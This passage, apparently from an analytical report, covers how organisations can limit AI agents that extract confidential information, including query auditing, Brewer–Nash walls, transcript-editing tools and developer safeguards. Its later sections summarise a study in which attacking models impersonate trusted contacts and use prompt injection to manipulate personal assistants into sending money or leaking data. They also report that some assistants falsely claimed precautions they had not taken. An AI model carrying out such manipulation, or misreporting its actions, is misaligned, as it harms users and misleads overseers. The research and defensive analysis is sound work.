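A refusal can reveal the answer. Suppose someone asks for the highest of three salaries and learns that it is £90,000, then asks for the highest of the first two. If that is also £90,000, the system can safely answer, because the third salary could be anything up to that amount. If it is lower, the third person must earn £90,000, so the system refuses, and the refusal reveals that salary. To avoid this, the system has to decide whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. Likewise, an assistant that refused only questions about motors would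 suggest to the sales manager that motors were the sensitive subject. It would be safer to send every question about future suppliers to purchasing, whether or not a change was coming.

Query auditing also fails when two users each ask half of the question and compare notes, or when a user combines the answers with facts learned elsewhere. It works best when software can calculate exactly what a set of answers reveals. Nobody can calculate what a pallet size and a missing part number reveal about a supplier, so in a company a model or a person would have to judge.

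David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a related rule in 1989 for consultants who advise competing clients. The rule groups competitors into classes, and a consultant may start with any client in a class but can't read a competitor's files after reading that client's. A consultant who has read one bank's files may still read an oil company's. The rule also restricts writing, because the consultant could otherwise copy the bank's secrets into the oil company's file, where a colleague who advises a rival bank might read them.

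This *Brewer–Nash wall* suits the vendor that runs interviewing assistants for many firms. If the vendor served both the pump company and a competing pump maker, no employee or agent that had read one firm's transcripts could read the other's. An intruder who took over one account would reach fewer clients. But a vendor who wants to sell secrets can switch the wall off. The wall would not have protected the supplier change, since all five facts belonged to one client. A company could build similar walls between its own departments' notes, but two people on different sides could still pool what they had read.

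### Letting people review their answers

People may be able to judge their answers better after a conversation is over. Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested this in *Disclose with Care*, where a chatbot interviewed 188 people in the United States about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely. A second group could also edit it, with software that highlighted personal details and offered to replace each with a placeholder or a vaguer phrase, such as "young adult" for an exact age. A control group could not edit.

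The highlighted suggestions cut personal details by 41.2%. Free editing increased them by 2.6%, because people used it to correct mistakes and add explanations. None of the edited messages in the highlighted group contained new material, compared with 29% in the free-editing group. Both groups felt about equally confident about what they had shared, so free editing reassured people without protecting them much. Ratings of the answers' relevance, clarity and detail did not differ significantly between the groups.

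The groups' final transcripts differ by more than this, with 0.11 personal details per message after highlighted editing and 0.25 in the control group. The highlighted group had apparently disclosed less before editing began, so the 41.2% is a better measure of the tool's effect. People who had disclosed the most removed a smaller share (36%) than those who had disclosed the least (62%). That is a bad sign for a company, because an agent would learn the most from its most talkative employees.

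The software looked for names, places, dates and similar details that are easy to recognise as personal. A pallet size is not on any such list, and adding motors to the list would hint at the secret. A safer version might show the warehouse planner who will be able to read each answer. The planner could then change "March" to "this spring" for readers outside the warehouse and keep the exact date for colleagues who have to order racking. Nobody seems to have tested whether staff would bother to do this, or whether it would make them more careful.

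The review has to happen before the assistant stores or uses the answer. Otherwise, the assistant may already have based its next question on it. The tool protects staff against careless collection by an approved assistant and against a colleague who later reads the notes, but a vendor or intruder who controls the system would see the unedited answers.

### What model developers can do

Developers can train models to refuse deceptive collection, monitor accounts for misuse and ban offenders. These are the only measures here that an outsider using a commercial model cannot leave out. They have worked where the request itself revealed the intent, as when Claude refused to help with a covert interrogation in the Syrian case.

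A request to document a company rarely shows whether the person asking intends to misuse the information. A new operations director might ask the pump company's assistant which suppliers, contracts and specifications will change this year in order to plan a handover. The sales manager might make an identical request in order to sell the answer. A model that refused both requests would be useless for documentation, and one that accepted both would help the sales manager steal information. The requests differ in who is asking and who will read the answer. The company can partly check these things, but the developer usually cannot.

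Developers can do more about lies, because a lie appears in the conversation. They can train a model never to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, and never to invent a colleague's consent. This training is also the most direct safeguard against an agent that starts deceiving people on its own, since it shapes the model's behaviour whatever the operator wants. It still needs other safeguards behind it, because researchers got round such training in the three main experiments on disclosure.

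Monitoring can find patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as one account running dozens of similar "consultancy" approaches. But monitoring and bans don't work against an operator who switches to an open model. The disclosure rule in Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers complete open-source AI systems but not models on their own. The European Commission only encourages the makers of these models to build in disclosure, and an operator who has the model's files could remove it by retraining the model.

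### When an AI assistant gives the answers

An agent may increasingly question employees' AI assistants. If the quality engineer's assistant can read the test schedule and reply to messages, someone can ask it about the sample motors while the engineer is asleep. In Sundaresan's proposed system, asking the assistant would be the normal way to consult a colleague.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how personal assistants cope with manipulation. In 320 simulated tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, a model posed as someone the user might trust and tried to persuade the assistant to send money or reveal sensitive information. The attacking model had some information about the user and could use only ordinary outside messages. It began with small requests, such as a parking fee, and worked up to large ones.

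The attack succeeded against every model at least some of the time. On the 160 Chinese tasks, it succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6 and 18.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference of two tasks. The weakest model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, against which it succeeded in 84.3% of cases. GPT-6 was not tested on the English tasks, where success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%.

The assistants could look up contacts or phone a relative, but none of the eleven models in its standard form verified more than 32% of the claims it had a chance to check. Checking did not reliably protect them. DeepSeek-v4 checked the most on the Chinese tasks, but the attack still succeeded in 75% of cases. In half of the tasks, checking could not help much because the channels for checking were closed or an accomplice confirmed the story.

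Some assistants also claimed to have taken precautions they had not, such as calling the police. An engineer might believe a note in which the assistant said it had confirmed a request with purchasing. The company should therefore rely on a record of the assistant's actions kept by other software, not on the assistant's own summary.

Extra safety instructions cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but on GLM-5 only from 61.8% to 36.9%. With these instructions, GLM-5 made more false claims about its actions (221 instead of 187), while GPT-5.4 made fewer (52 instead of 64). When the attacker also planted commands in its messages (prompt injection), attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 45% of cases despite the extra instructions.

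These tasks involved money and credentials, which an assistant has an obvious reason to guard. He and colleagues did not test harmless-sounding workplace questions, but an assistant that can be persuaded to make a bank transfer seems unlikely to withhold a pallet size. Even an assistant that strongly resisted fraud might still reveal such details, since answering colleagues' routine questions is part of its job.

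Even so, a company can control its employees' assistants in ways that it cannot control its employees. It can have software check the label on every answer before the assistant sends it, route any outside question to a named person, and log the subjects that come up across all the assistants. Because these controls apply to the assistant that answers, they work even against an outsider using a private model, whom nearly every other limit fails to reach. They would not work if the outsider messaged an employee directly.
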